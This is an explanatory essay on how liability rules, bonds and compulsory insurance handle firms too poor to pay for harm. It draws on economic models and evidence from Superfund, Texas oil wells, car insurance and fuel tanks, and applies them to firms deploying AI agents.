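Under the Superfund law, a lender could become liable by getting too involved in a borrower's business, and courts disagreed about how much was too much. Boyer and Laffont report that in *United States v. Mirabile* the court treated Mellon Bank as an operator because its employees visited the site regularly and had set up a reporting system. Two less involved lenders escaped liability. A rule like this gives lenders a reason not to monitor their borrowers. The later *Fleet Factors* decision went further and treated a lender as liable because it had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled its waste.

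*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) found that after Congress narrowed lenders' liability in 1996, borrowers polluted more on site, invested less in cleaner technology and committed 17.54% more environmental violations. The effects were stronger for firms close to bankruptcy. If Pitchford's effect had dominated, borrowers should have become more careful. Liable lenders had evidently been restraining their borrowers, perhaps because a bank can inspect land before accepting it as security.

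A 2008 court ruling, *Apex Oil*, reduced the cleanup duties that a company could escape in bankruptcy, which left less money for its creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, financially stressed companies with such duties then paid more to borrow, did more to prevent pollution and released less of it. In Che and Spier's example, companies take less care when loans become riskier, but here the creditors' pressure seems to have mattered more. Starks questioned the sample because the ruling bound only courts in the Seventh Circuit, where 55 of the more than 700 companies were located.

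Together, these studies are more favourable to lender liability than Pitchford's model is. Whether their findings would hold for AI depends on what the lender can check. An ordinary bank would struggle to judge an AI agent's safeguards, but a cloud company that both lends to a start-up and runs its software could see much more.

### The companies behind an AI business

A start-up built on another company's model may be judgment-proof without intending to be, because it rents its computing power and licenses the model, so it owns little of what it uses. Borrowing to pay its owners can leave even less for victims. If the payments firm borrows $900,000 against its customer contracts and pays the cash to its founders, only $100,000 is left for victims. The safeguards that cost $50,000 a year would then save the firm only $1,000 a year. Under residual liability, the developer would owe $9.9 million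 instead of $9 million, which gives it a reason to limit its customers' borrowing and dividends by contract.

A court could try to recover the $900,000 if the founders took it to cheat creditors. If they took it as an ordinary dividend years before the company failed, while it was healthy, victims would probably need a new statute to recover it.

When a large company puts a risky AI product in a subsidiary with few assets, the parent's liability depends more on its own conduct than on its shareholding. Even after *Bestfoods*, a parent is liable for a facility it runs itself. By analogy, if the parent trained the model, set the agent's permissions or supervised its work, victims could sue the parent for its own carelessness without piercing the veil. Such suits may reach more parents in AI than in chemicals, because an AI subsidiary often depends on its parent's model and engineers. Making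 a parent pay simply because it owns a subsidiary with too little money would generally take legislation.

The same distinction applies to cloud companies that have invested in developers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. A cloud company that sells a developer's model to its own customers may be liable for how it does so, but a court can't hold it liable merely for owning shares. In the $300 billion disaster, an investor that owned 20% of the developer would owe $40 billion under a proportional statute. Under LoPucki's rule, it would owe nothing unless it controlled the developer.

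Lawyers would then argue over whether a board seat, a veto or a large computing contract amounted to control. An investor might give up its right to block a dangerous release to avoid being treated as having control, much as a bank might have stopped visiting a polluted site after *Mirabile*. A statute could prevent this by excluding safety inspections and safety vetoes from the definition of control.

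Controller liability also fails when a company has no human controller. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) warns of such companies, which would be run by algorithms. Victims of such a company could collect only from the money it still held or from someone who had guaranteed its debts.

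## Requiring money in advance: minimum assets and bonds

The law can make a business show that it could pay for harm before any happens, rather than leaving the question of who can pay until afterward. For example, it could require the payments firm to have $6 million available to cover harm caused by its agent before switching the agent on.

Under a minimum asset rule, the firm only has to own $6 million. It can use the money in the business, so the money may be gone by the time the agent fails. Victims also still compete with the firm's other creditors for what is left. With a cash deposit, a regulator or trustee holds the $6 million, pays it to the victims after a failure, and otherwise returns it when the firm stops using the agent. With a surety bond, a guarantor (usually an insurer or a bank) promises to pay up to $6 million if the firm doesn't. The guarantor then pursues the firm for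 the money, whereas a liability insurer normally bears the loss. Florida lets companies that handle hazardous waste choose among such methods, insurance, and a corporate guarantee, as Kim and Koh (2019) note in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*.

### Whom a minimum should keep out

In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum asset rule helps only by excluding the poorest people, who have the least to lose. But some of them should take part, because they would gain more than the harm they would cause, even if they didn't take proper care.

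Suppose ten firms worth $1 million each want to use the payments agent. None would install the safeguards, so each would cause $200,000 a year of expected harm. If eight firms gain $30,000 a year from using the agent and two gain $300,000, excluding all ten makes society $1.16 million a year better off. If three gain $30,000 and seven gain $300,000, excluding all ten makes society $190,000 a year worse off. Shavell proves that some minimum is worthwhile if and only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm done by someone who takes no care.

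He also proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm. A firm with $9.9 million installs the safeguards and expects to pay $149,000 a year for care and damages, only $1,000 less than the cost to society. Excluding the firm could prevent a loss to society of at most $1,000 a year, but it might also shut down a business whose benefits far exceed its costs.

In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 from it and the rest would gain $15. Since the expected harm is $10, only those who gain $15 should take part. Requiring at least $50 in assets is enough to deter the others, because someone with $50 at stake expects to lose $5, as much as they would gain. Raising the minimum to $100 would only exclude people with between $50 and $100 who should take part.

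These results treat assets as fixed. If a good business can find investors instead of closing, a minimum does less damage and can be set higher. The new money also gives the business more to lose, so it takes more care. Shavell still expects the best minimum to be below the full harm, because raising money is costly.

Kim and Koh reach a harsher conclusion about precautions that limit the damage, such as the transfer limit that halves the payments agent's possible harm to $5 million. A firm won't pay for that limit unless it has at least $7.5 million. In Shavell's model, a firm whose assets fall just short of the full harm is almost as careful as it should be. In Kim and Koh's, a firm with $7.4 million is no more careful than one with nothing, and could do the whole $10 million of harm. It can therefore be right to ban every firm with too little to lose to take care. In the payments example,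 a ban is right if the firms just below $7.5 million that would choose to enter gain less, on average, than the $200,000 of harm each is expected to cause a year. The minimum asset requirement would then be higher than the $5 million of harm that a careful firm could do.

Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, found that a minimum generally does more harm than good when the possible victims are the firm's own customers. Suppose the payments firm's clients, rather than outsiders, would lose the $10 million. If they know that the firm has only $1 million and no safeguards, they expect $180,000 a year in uncompensated losses and will pay that much less for its service. Safeguards would reduce those expected losses to $90,000, so the firm could charge $90,000 more by spending $50,000 on them. It would therefore install them without any asset rule.

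Even if clients can't see a firm's safeguards, they can take into account that poor firms tend to skip them. If they can't see the firm's assets either, richer firms will publish their accounts to attract business, and clients will assume that a firm that doesn't is poor. That is a lot to expect of a consumer choosing an AI service, and it works only if firms can prove what they own. But Shavell points out that a state able to enforce a minimum asset requirement could publish each firm's assets instead.

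### What a bond changes for the payments firm

If the payments firm had to deposit $6 million of its own money, installing the safeguards would cut its expected losses by $60,000 a year, so it would spend the $50,000 on them. But cash is an expensive way to secure against a rare disaster. If the firm could earn five percentage points more by using the $6 million in its business, the deposit would cost it $300,000 a year, more than the expected harm from a careless agent.

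A firm worth $1 million can't lodge the required sum, so it needs a surety. Suppose the surety could recover the firm's $1 million after paying the victims. The surety would then lose $5 million, and to cover its expected losses it would have to charge $100,000 a year if the firm had no safeguards and $50,000 if it did. Installing safeguards would save the firm $50,000 in premiums and $10,000 in its own expected losses. That is $60,000 in total, the same as it would save if it had lodged its own money.

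This requires the surety to find out whether the safeguards work and whether the firm keeps using them. A surety that can't tell will charge $100,000 either way, and the firm will save only $10,000 by being careful. The bond still discourages the least useful businesses, since the firm now needs to gain $120,000 a year from the agent to make it worthwhile, up from $20,000. The victims collect $6 million with or without the safeguards. Under residual liability, the developer would owe the remaining $4 million instead of $9 million.

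### Oil and gas wells in Texas

The oil and gas industry in Texas provides unusually good evidence on what bonds do. Operators are supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a firm about to close has a reason to leave the job to the state. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that nearly all abandoned wells were left by small firms that together accounted for a fifth of the state's production. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, most often because the company had gone out of business with no assets.

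Texas began requiring bonds in 1991 but let firms with a good record pay $100 a year instead, and firms chose this option in 76% of licence renewals. In 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to every producer. A firm had to post either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more. About 97% of bonded firms used a guarantor instead of depositing their own assets. The usual annual premium was 1–2.5% of the bond, but firms with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10–15% and might also have to provide collateral. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

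Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to separate the effect of the bonds from other changes in the industry. The rule pushed an extra 5–7% of firms out of business, according to the paper's online appendix. The share leaving rose from 16.5% in the previous year to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms, but stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. The firms that left had committed 42% more environmental violations per well than those that stayed, according to the 2015 version of the study.

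The smallest 80% of firms that remained cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that the cost of that production to society may have exceeded its benefit.

After the change, the number of wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and well blowouts fell by about two-thirds. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows no meaningful change in violations among large drillers, which is what the theory predicts for companies that could already pay.

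Careless firms leaving the industry explain only part of this. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by an estimated 16% among firms that stayed in business throughout, compared with 19% for the whole industry. The pollution results are less certain than the closure results because they come mainly from comparing the years before and after the change, when something else might also have changed. But Boomhower still found that blowouts fell by about half when he compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, so a nationwide improvement in drilling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

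### Bonds that were too small

The Texas bonds helped even though they covered only part of the cost. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). At the bottom of that range, a firm with 100 wells would need $2 million to plug them, eight times its $250,000 blanket bond. During the pandemic, the state still had more than 6,000 abandoned wells and expected to spend over $300 million cleaning them up. Low financial requirements were among the policies to blame, according to a report described in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

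*Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with what 13 state agencies had spent plugging abandoned wells, and found that the bonds were lower than the average cost for 11 of the agencies. Federal bonds were also too low. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025) explains that the federal government set its minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960s, including $10,000 for an individual lease, and did not adjust them for inflation. Those minimums remained in place until 2023.

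A low bond also makes it easier for a rich company to pass its liabilities to a poor one. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a study of four states by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, found that wells earning little revenue were especially likely to change hands and to go to companies with lower revenue. Five years later, non-producing wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than other wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, an oil company that arrived in New Mexico in 2015, was bankrupt within four years and left behind 401 wells, most of them idle. A company could similarly sell a risky AI service to a buyer with no assets. To prevent this, the law would have to require the buyer to post its own bond before taking over.

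### Proposals for AI

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a registered fund for each AI agent, which would work much like a cash deposit but be tied to the agent rather than to the business that deploys it. Requiring the business to provide the bond would solve the problem of agents that copy themselves, because the business would remain responsible for every copy it ran.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the developers of the most advanced models. These bonds are investments rather than guarantees. Investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The developer does not have to repay their losses, so its financial reward for safety is a lower interest rate. If investors put up $500 million and faced a 1% chance each year of losing it all, they would want at least $5 million a year in extra interest.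 A developer that halved the risk could save $2.5 million a year, provided investors could see that it had done so.

The article argues that developers may want this protection because some already face lawsuits. That is plausible for losses they would have to pay themselves. But a developer worth $100 billion has no financial reason to pay for protection against $200 billion of damages beyond that amount, just as the payments firm had no reason to insure against losses beyond its own assets. A voluntary market would probably leave the largest losses uncovered.

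Other proposals would create liability without requiring developers to set aside money to pay for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It doesn't require a bond or reserves, and its definition of a developer excludes passive investors and lenders. If a small developer caused such a catastrophe, its victims might win in court and still collect very little.

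### Setting the amount

Texas could set its bonds by the foot because it had a reasonable estimate of what plugging cost, and every well needs plugging eventually. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. But a regulator can get firms to take precautions without knowing the full harm. The payments firm installs the safeguards once it has $5 million at stake, whether a failure would cost outsiders $10 million or $50 million. The regulator still needs to know roughly how well the safeguards work. And if the harm turns out to be $50 million, a $5 million bond leaves most of it unpaid.

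The size of the bond could also depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the bond had to equal 60% of the most harm the agent could cause. The transfer limit would then reduce the bond from $6 million to $3 million. The surety's possible loss, after recovering the firm's $1 million, would fall from $5 million to $2 million. At a 2% risk of failure, the premium would fall by $60,000 a year, enough to cover the limit's $50,000 cost. With a fixed bond of $6 million, the limit would cut the premium by only $20,000, and the firm would leave it out. Linking the bond to the agent's permissions would therefore encourage the precautions that small firms are most likely to neglect. Utah has moved in a similar direction with oil and gas, and now requires larger bonds from operators with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action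 to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

Start-ups would find it harder than established companies to get any bond. Boomhower notes that the cost of assessing a firm and tying up its collateral can keep out firms that ought to be in business. A careful AI start-up with no record may look as risky to a surety as a careless one. In Texas, larger producers took over most of the lost production and sold the same oil, but an AI start-up may offer something that no large company does. Driving small firms out could also leave more customers dependent on the same few systems, so one fault would affect more of them at once.

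Exempting small firms would defeat the purpose, because they are the least able to pay. It makes more sense to exempt uses that can't do much harm to outsiders. A start-up whose software summarizes documents would then need no bond, but one whose software controls boilers would need one.

Texas could enforce its rule by refusing to renew a producer's licence, but a business often needs no licence to use an AI agent. A developer that runs its own model could instead ask for proof of a bond before letting an agent make payments or operate machinery, and residual liability would give it a good reason to do so. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer could skip the bond unless a bank or another business they deal with required proof of one.

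## Compulsory liability insurance: when it makes people more careful

When a firm has liability insurance, it pays a premium and the insurer bears the loss up to the policy limit, whereas with a surety bond the firm ultimately bears the loss. Most countries already require drivers to carry liability insurance. Whether a similar rule would make AI deployers more careful depends largely on how much of the deployers' conduct their insurers can observe.

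### Turning a rare loss into a regular bill

Shavell imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay only $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, an insurer that charges only its expected claims will charge him $5,000. He can afford that premium, though he could never pay a $500,000 judgment, and he will give up the activity if it isn't worth $5,000 to him.

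The premium can also give him a reason to take care. A precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 if he is uninsured. With the policy, it would cut his premium by $500, but only if the insurer can tell that he has taken it.

If the insurer can't tell how careful a policyholder is, insurance makes him less careful. One familiar cause is moral hazard. Someone who might owe $100,000 and has $80,000 of cover would pay only $20,000 himself. Shavell adds a less obvious cause, which affects people whom an accident would ruin even with insurance. Someone with $200,000 who might owe $1 million would lose everything even if he had $500,000 of cover. But if the policy costs $30,000, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he has less reason to be careful. Pitchford found the same effect with liable lenders.

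Compulsory liability insurance makes people more careful and discourages activities whose benefits don't justify the risk of harm, if insurers can observe care and base premiums on it. If they can't, it still discourages those activities but makes people less careful.

Jost's *Limited Liability and the Requirement to Purchase Insurance* (1996) had already argued for mandates when insurers can control precautions. Gómez (2000), in *Cars and Accidents (II)*, calls this a kind of privatized law enforcement, which may suit companies that create environmental hazards. Jost finds that the best requirement is full cover, but Shavell disagrees because some people can't afford the premium. In his example, full cover costs $10,000, so someone with $8,000 can't take part in the activity even if it is worth $15,000 to him. Shavell does favour full cover for businesses if insurers can observe care, because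 businesses can often borrow against their expected profits.

### The payments firm with insurance

Suppose the law requires the payments firm, which has $1 million, to insure for the full $10 million. If the premium equals expected claims, the policy costs $200,000 a year without the safeguards and $100,000 with them. If the insurer can check whether the safeguards are in place, the firm spends $50,000 a year on them to save $100,000 in premiums. The firm then bears the full cost to society of using the agent, $150,000 a year, so it uses the agent only if it gains more than that from doing so.

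The transfer limit saves the firm nothing when it is uninsured, but with full cover it would also cut the firm's premium, from $200,000 to $100,000.

If the insurer can't check whether the firm has safeguards, it has to assume there are none and charge $200,000. The firm then installs none, because they would cost $50,000 and save it nothing. But it wouldn't have installed them without insurance either. The mandate weakens the incentive to install safeguards only for firms with at least $5 million in assets, which had enough at stake to install them before. A firm with $6 million in assets and full cover no longer loses anything when the agent fails, so it drops the safeguards, and its expected harm doubles to $200,000 a year.

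Polborn's *Mandatory Insurance and the Judgement Proof Problem* (1998) points to a way around this. As Gómez explains it, a driver who insures only the gap between the possible harm and his own wealth need not be less careful than he would be uninsured. Most of the statutes that Shavell examined work roughly like this, because they count a person's own assets towards the required amount. The $6 million firm would buy about $4 million of cover and still have almost $6 million to lose, so it would keep the safeguards.

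Shavell's premium effect weakens this result only slightly. A firm worth $5.05 million pays $50,000 for $5 million of cover and has $5 million left at stake, just enough to justify the safeguards. Firms worth between $5 million and $5.05 million would drop the safeguards.

| Rule | Safeguards at the $1 million firm | It enters for a yearly gain above | Safeguards at the $6 million firm | It enters for a yearly gain above |
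|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | No | $20,000 | Yes | $110,000 |
| Full cover, insurer can check | Yes | $150,000 | Yes | $150,000 |
| Full cover, insurer can't check | No | $200,000 | No | $200,000 |
| Cover for the gap only, insurer can't check | No | $200,000 | Yes | $150,000 |

Covering only the gap costs more to administer, since someone has to keep track of what each firm is worth. It also does nothing to make the $1 million firm careful.

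Insurers that can't see precautions often use deductibles (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first) or raise the premium after a claim. Neither would do much here. A deductible would have to be about $5 million to make the safeguards worthwhile, which is more than the small firm has. Because failures are rare, insurers can learn little from claims records about which firms have the safeguards. About 82% of firms without them would go ten years without a failure, compared with about 90% of firms with them.

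### When a minimum asset rule works better

Shavell gives an example in which a minimum asset rule beats any insurance requirement, because insurers can't observe care. An activity may cause $100 of harm, and spending $2.49 on care cuts the chance of that harm from 15% to 10%. Half of people have $50 and half have $20. In each group, half the people would gain $13 from the activity and the other half $5. With care, the activity's expected cost to society is $12.49, so only people who would gain $13 should take part.

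Suppose the law requires people to have $50 in assets. Taking care saves the richer people $2.50, one cent more than it costs, so they take it. They expect to pay $7.49 in total, so those who would gain only $5 stay out. The rule also excludes everyone with $20. Care would save these people only $1, so they would take none, and they would cause $15 in expected harm, which is more than even a $13 gain.

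An insurance requirement lets the poorer people take part if they buy coverage. To make insurance too expensive for them, the law would have to require more than $86.66 of coverage, so that the 15% premium exceeded $13. But the richer people would have to buy the same coverage, and the premium would leave them with less than $46.34 to lose. Taking care would then save them at most $2.32, so they would stop doing it.

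Insurance works better when taking care does little to reduce the risk. In Shavell's earlier example, an activity had a fixed 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, and a $50 asset minimum kept out poorer people who would have gained $15 from it. If the law instead requires assets and insurance totaling $100, anyone with $10 can afford to take part. The expected cost of $10 still deters people who would gain only $5.

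For AI agents, this favours an asset rule when insurers can't verify important precautions and the poorest deployers add little value. But most small businesses can't raise $5 million, whereas many could pay an insurance premium.

### Car insurance and traffic deaths

Motor insurers can see a customer's accident record but usually not how he drives, so car insurance offers a test of what happens when insurers can't observe care. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and 45 states required it by 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) used the spread of these laws between 1970 and 1998 to test whether insured drivers take less care. They concluded that insurance leads to more traffic deaths.

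In the 2003 working paper, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that requiring insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They left out states with no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits between drivers and which states usually adopted together with compulsory insurance. They also estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%.

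Together, the two figures imply that a mandate increases deaths by roughly 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared mandates with deaths directly, they found no clear increase. The estimate was negative over the whole period and positive in a four-year window around each new law, and neither differed reliably from zero. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. They also cite work by Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect on deaths. However, higher required minimums were associated with higher death rates in American states between 1982 and 2006. The evidence points in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

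A careless driver risks his own life, which gives him a reason to be careful even when he is insured. Nobody at the payments firm is in physical danger from its agent, so insurance could reduce the firm's care more than it reduces a driver's.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks are a better test of what happens when insurers can see the precautions owners take. Most belong to petrol stations, many of them small businesses that couldn't afford to clean up a serious leak. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund.

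Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged owners a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank each year, however likely the tanks were to leak. A tax on fuel supplied most of the money. Michigan's fund ran out, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois kept its fund going by raising its fuel tax. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares what happened next.

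| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere as federal rules forced owners to upgrade or remove old tanks, but Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

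Private insurers had given owners a reason to replace old tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year sooner cost a station about $2,700 but could save it about $3,300 in premiums. With a flat fee, replacing them early would not have lowered its premiums.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than its neighbours did, but the ones it lost had been more likely to leak. Risk-based premiums thus seem to have encouraged more care and driven out some of the most dangerous stations.

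Some of the fall may have had other causes. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. It also changed its liability and cleanup rules at about the same time, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013). Owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and buyers normally test a site before buying it. Yin and colleagues called for similar studies of the nine other states that later closed their funds.

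Both systems guaranteed money for cleanups, so the comparison shows the value of risk-based premiums rather than of compulsory cover itself. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) studied the wider history of the tank programmes and also found that insurance reduced leaks. They argue that a mandate is easier to enforce than a safety rule, because the regulator only has to confirm that a firm has a policy, not that its precautions work. For AI, the insurer would then have to judge whether the precautions work, which it may or may not be able to do.

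Michigan eventually went back to a public fund. The Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board judged private insurance acceptable but "not the best method" of providing reliable protection, and by 2018 a fee of one cent a gallon was paying for a new fund (Reisner 2018). Six of the board's nine members came from fuel companies or their trade associations, which stood to save on premiums. But their complaint that insurance didn't pay reliably had some support.

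### What a required policy may not cover

A business can buy the insurance the law requires and still leave its victims unpaid. Of 25 insurance policies for storage tanks that the US Environmental Protection Agency (2011) examined, 22 excluded losses caused by breaking environmental law. A similar exclusion in an AI policy could cancel the cover whenever a deployer had ignored a safety rule. Another policy covered a tank installed in 1961, but only for leaks that began after August 2002. An AI insurer might likewise refuse to pay for a fault that was already in the model when the policy began.

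Insurers told the EPA that they rarely refused a claim altogether. In a 2009 Michigan survey, seven of the 20 tank owners who had made claims reported a complete refusal. But only 62 of the 556 owners surveyed replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so.

Insurers normally exclude harm that the policyholder intends. The tank insurers said they cover losses that are unexpected and accidental. A swindler who plans to defraud retirees can't insure against the damages he will owe, and he would ignore a law requiring him to. Even if he could buy a policy, it would only make fraud safer for him. For similar reasons, the law forbids insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties.

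If a court held the AI company liable for carelessly letting him use its model, the company's insurer could still pay his victims, because the company didn't intend the fraud. Requiring developers to carry insurance could therefore help in cases where requiring users to carry it would be useless.

Required amounts also go out of date. The $1 million minimum for fuel tanks was the same in 2011 as in the late 1980s, although prices had nearly doubled. The right amount for an AI agent could change much faster, since a deployer can raise the agent's transfer limit within hours. A requirement that is too low also removes the reward for limiting damage. If the payments firm had only $5 million of cover, its insurer would pay $5 million after a failure whether the harm was $5 million or $10 million, so it would offer no discount for the transfer limit.

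Some businesses will buy no insurance even when the law requires it, as some drivers do. In 1997, the estimated share of uninsured drivers ranged from 4% in Maine to 30% in Colorado and South Carolina. Cohen and Dehejia found that checking insurance when people registered their cars cut the share by a further 1.7 percentage points, while checking it after accidents had no clear effect.

The payments firm would have a strong incentive to evade a mandate. Full cover and the safeguards would cost it $150,000 a year, while going without both would cost it an expected $20,000. Even a penalty that took its whole $1 million would deter it only if the regulator had at least about a 13% chance of catching it each year. As with bonds, developers could check that firms have the required cover.

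### Getting the money to victims

Victims collect more reliably if they can claim directly from the insurer, which Gómez notes Spanish law allows. The US tank rules require the insurer to pay even when the policyholder is bankrupt. The insurer must also pay the victim any deductible, then recover it from the policyholder. Without similar protection, the payments firm's victims might have to compete with its other creditors for the insurance money, or might lose the amount of the deductible if the firm couldn't pay it.

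Making careless policyholders repay their insurer is a better response than cancelling their cover. Under Spanish law, if a drunk driver causes an accident, the insurer can pay the victim and then recover the money from the driver. An insurer covering harm caused with AI could do the same with a deployer that broke a safety rule. The deployer might be unable to repay, but that risk would give the insurer a reason to check the deployer's precautions before selling it a policy.

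In Spain, victims of uninsured drivers can claim from a public body, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by AI when the deployer had ignored the insurance mandate. If the fund charged every insured business the same fee, careful businesses would pay as much as careless ones, as they did under Michigan's first tank fund. A levy set as a percentage of each premium would avoid this, provided the premiums reflected the risk.

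A fund might also pass more of its money on to victims than lawsuits do. Shavell cites a 2002 survey by the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin, in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid and lawyers took much of the rest. To deter uninsured deployers, the fund would still have to pursue them for what it had paid out.

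## Can insurers judge and price AI risk?

A law requiring the payments firm to carry $10 million of insurance is useful only if an insurer will sell it the policy, and the law makes the firm more careful only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards are in place. As of late 2026, many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary business policies, and scholars disagree about whether insurers can judge AI risks well enough to reduce them.

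### AI exclusions in ordinary business policies

Many business policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for harm an AI system causes because nothing in the policy excludes it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. It has some value to victims because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes, courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

In January 2026 insurers gained standard wording from Verisk that excludes some harms arising from generative AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office has helped most insurers worldwide with policy wording, according to Insurance News. One of the three optional forms, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes libel) if they arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes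 Omnipresent* (2026). Another, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury.

The definition of generative AI is broad. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes it as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. The heating company's agent probably qualifies if it runs on a language model, even though a boiler did the damage. The company's insurer could then refuse to pay the injured passers-by under CG 40 47, but would still have to pay them under the narrower form.

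Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage. For example, if an employee had approved the agent's command, an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether the explosion arose from AI.

American regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI-related damages from coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal" because insurers are refusing the risk instead of setting standards for it.

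The approvals don't show how many businesses have lost cover, since an insurer can get permission for an exclusion and not use it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover financial losses from faulty work. The payments firm would need an errors and omissions policy, because its agent causes financial losses rather than injuries.

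### Specialist policies and developers' own cover

Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI losses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, say very little of this insurance exists so far but expect it to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

One new company, Harbor, plans to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk. It had just raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That is only enough to pay for one failure at the payments firm, so a company this size would need backing from larger insurers to cover many such firms.

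*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that developers commonly rely on errors and omissions insurance, general liability insurance for physical harm, and cyber insurance, which occasionally covers security failures that an AI agent causes. These policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. The article gives no limits for the policies that OpenAI or Anthropic hold. It estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of liability cover in total, which would pay less than 7% of the damages in the $300 billion disaster.

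The limit is far lower for AI catastrophes. Insurers indicated that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the policy limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. A developer would probably find no insurer willing to sell much more than $500 million of cover.

### Where insurers might reduce harm

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if developers must buy insurance. He states that the company did not fund the research. He had already argued for AI insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist.

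Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if the firm was already too careless before it was insured and the insurer has the motive and means to correct the causes. Being judgment-proof is one such cause. A firm may also skimp on safety because it is racing for market share, because rivals would benefit from its safety research without paying for it, or because its founders are overconfident. Managers may neglect a rare disaster because it would probably happen after they have left, if at all.

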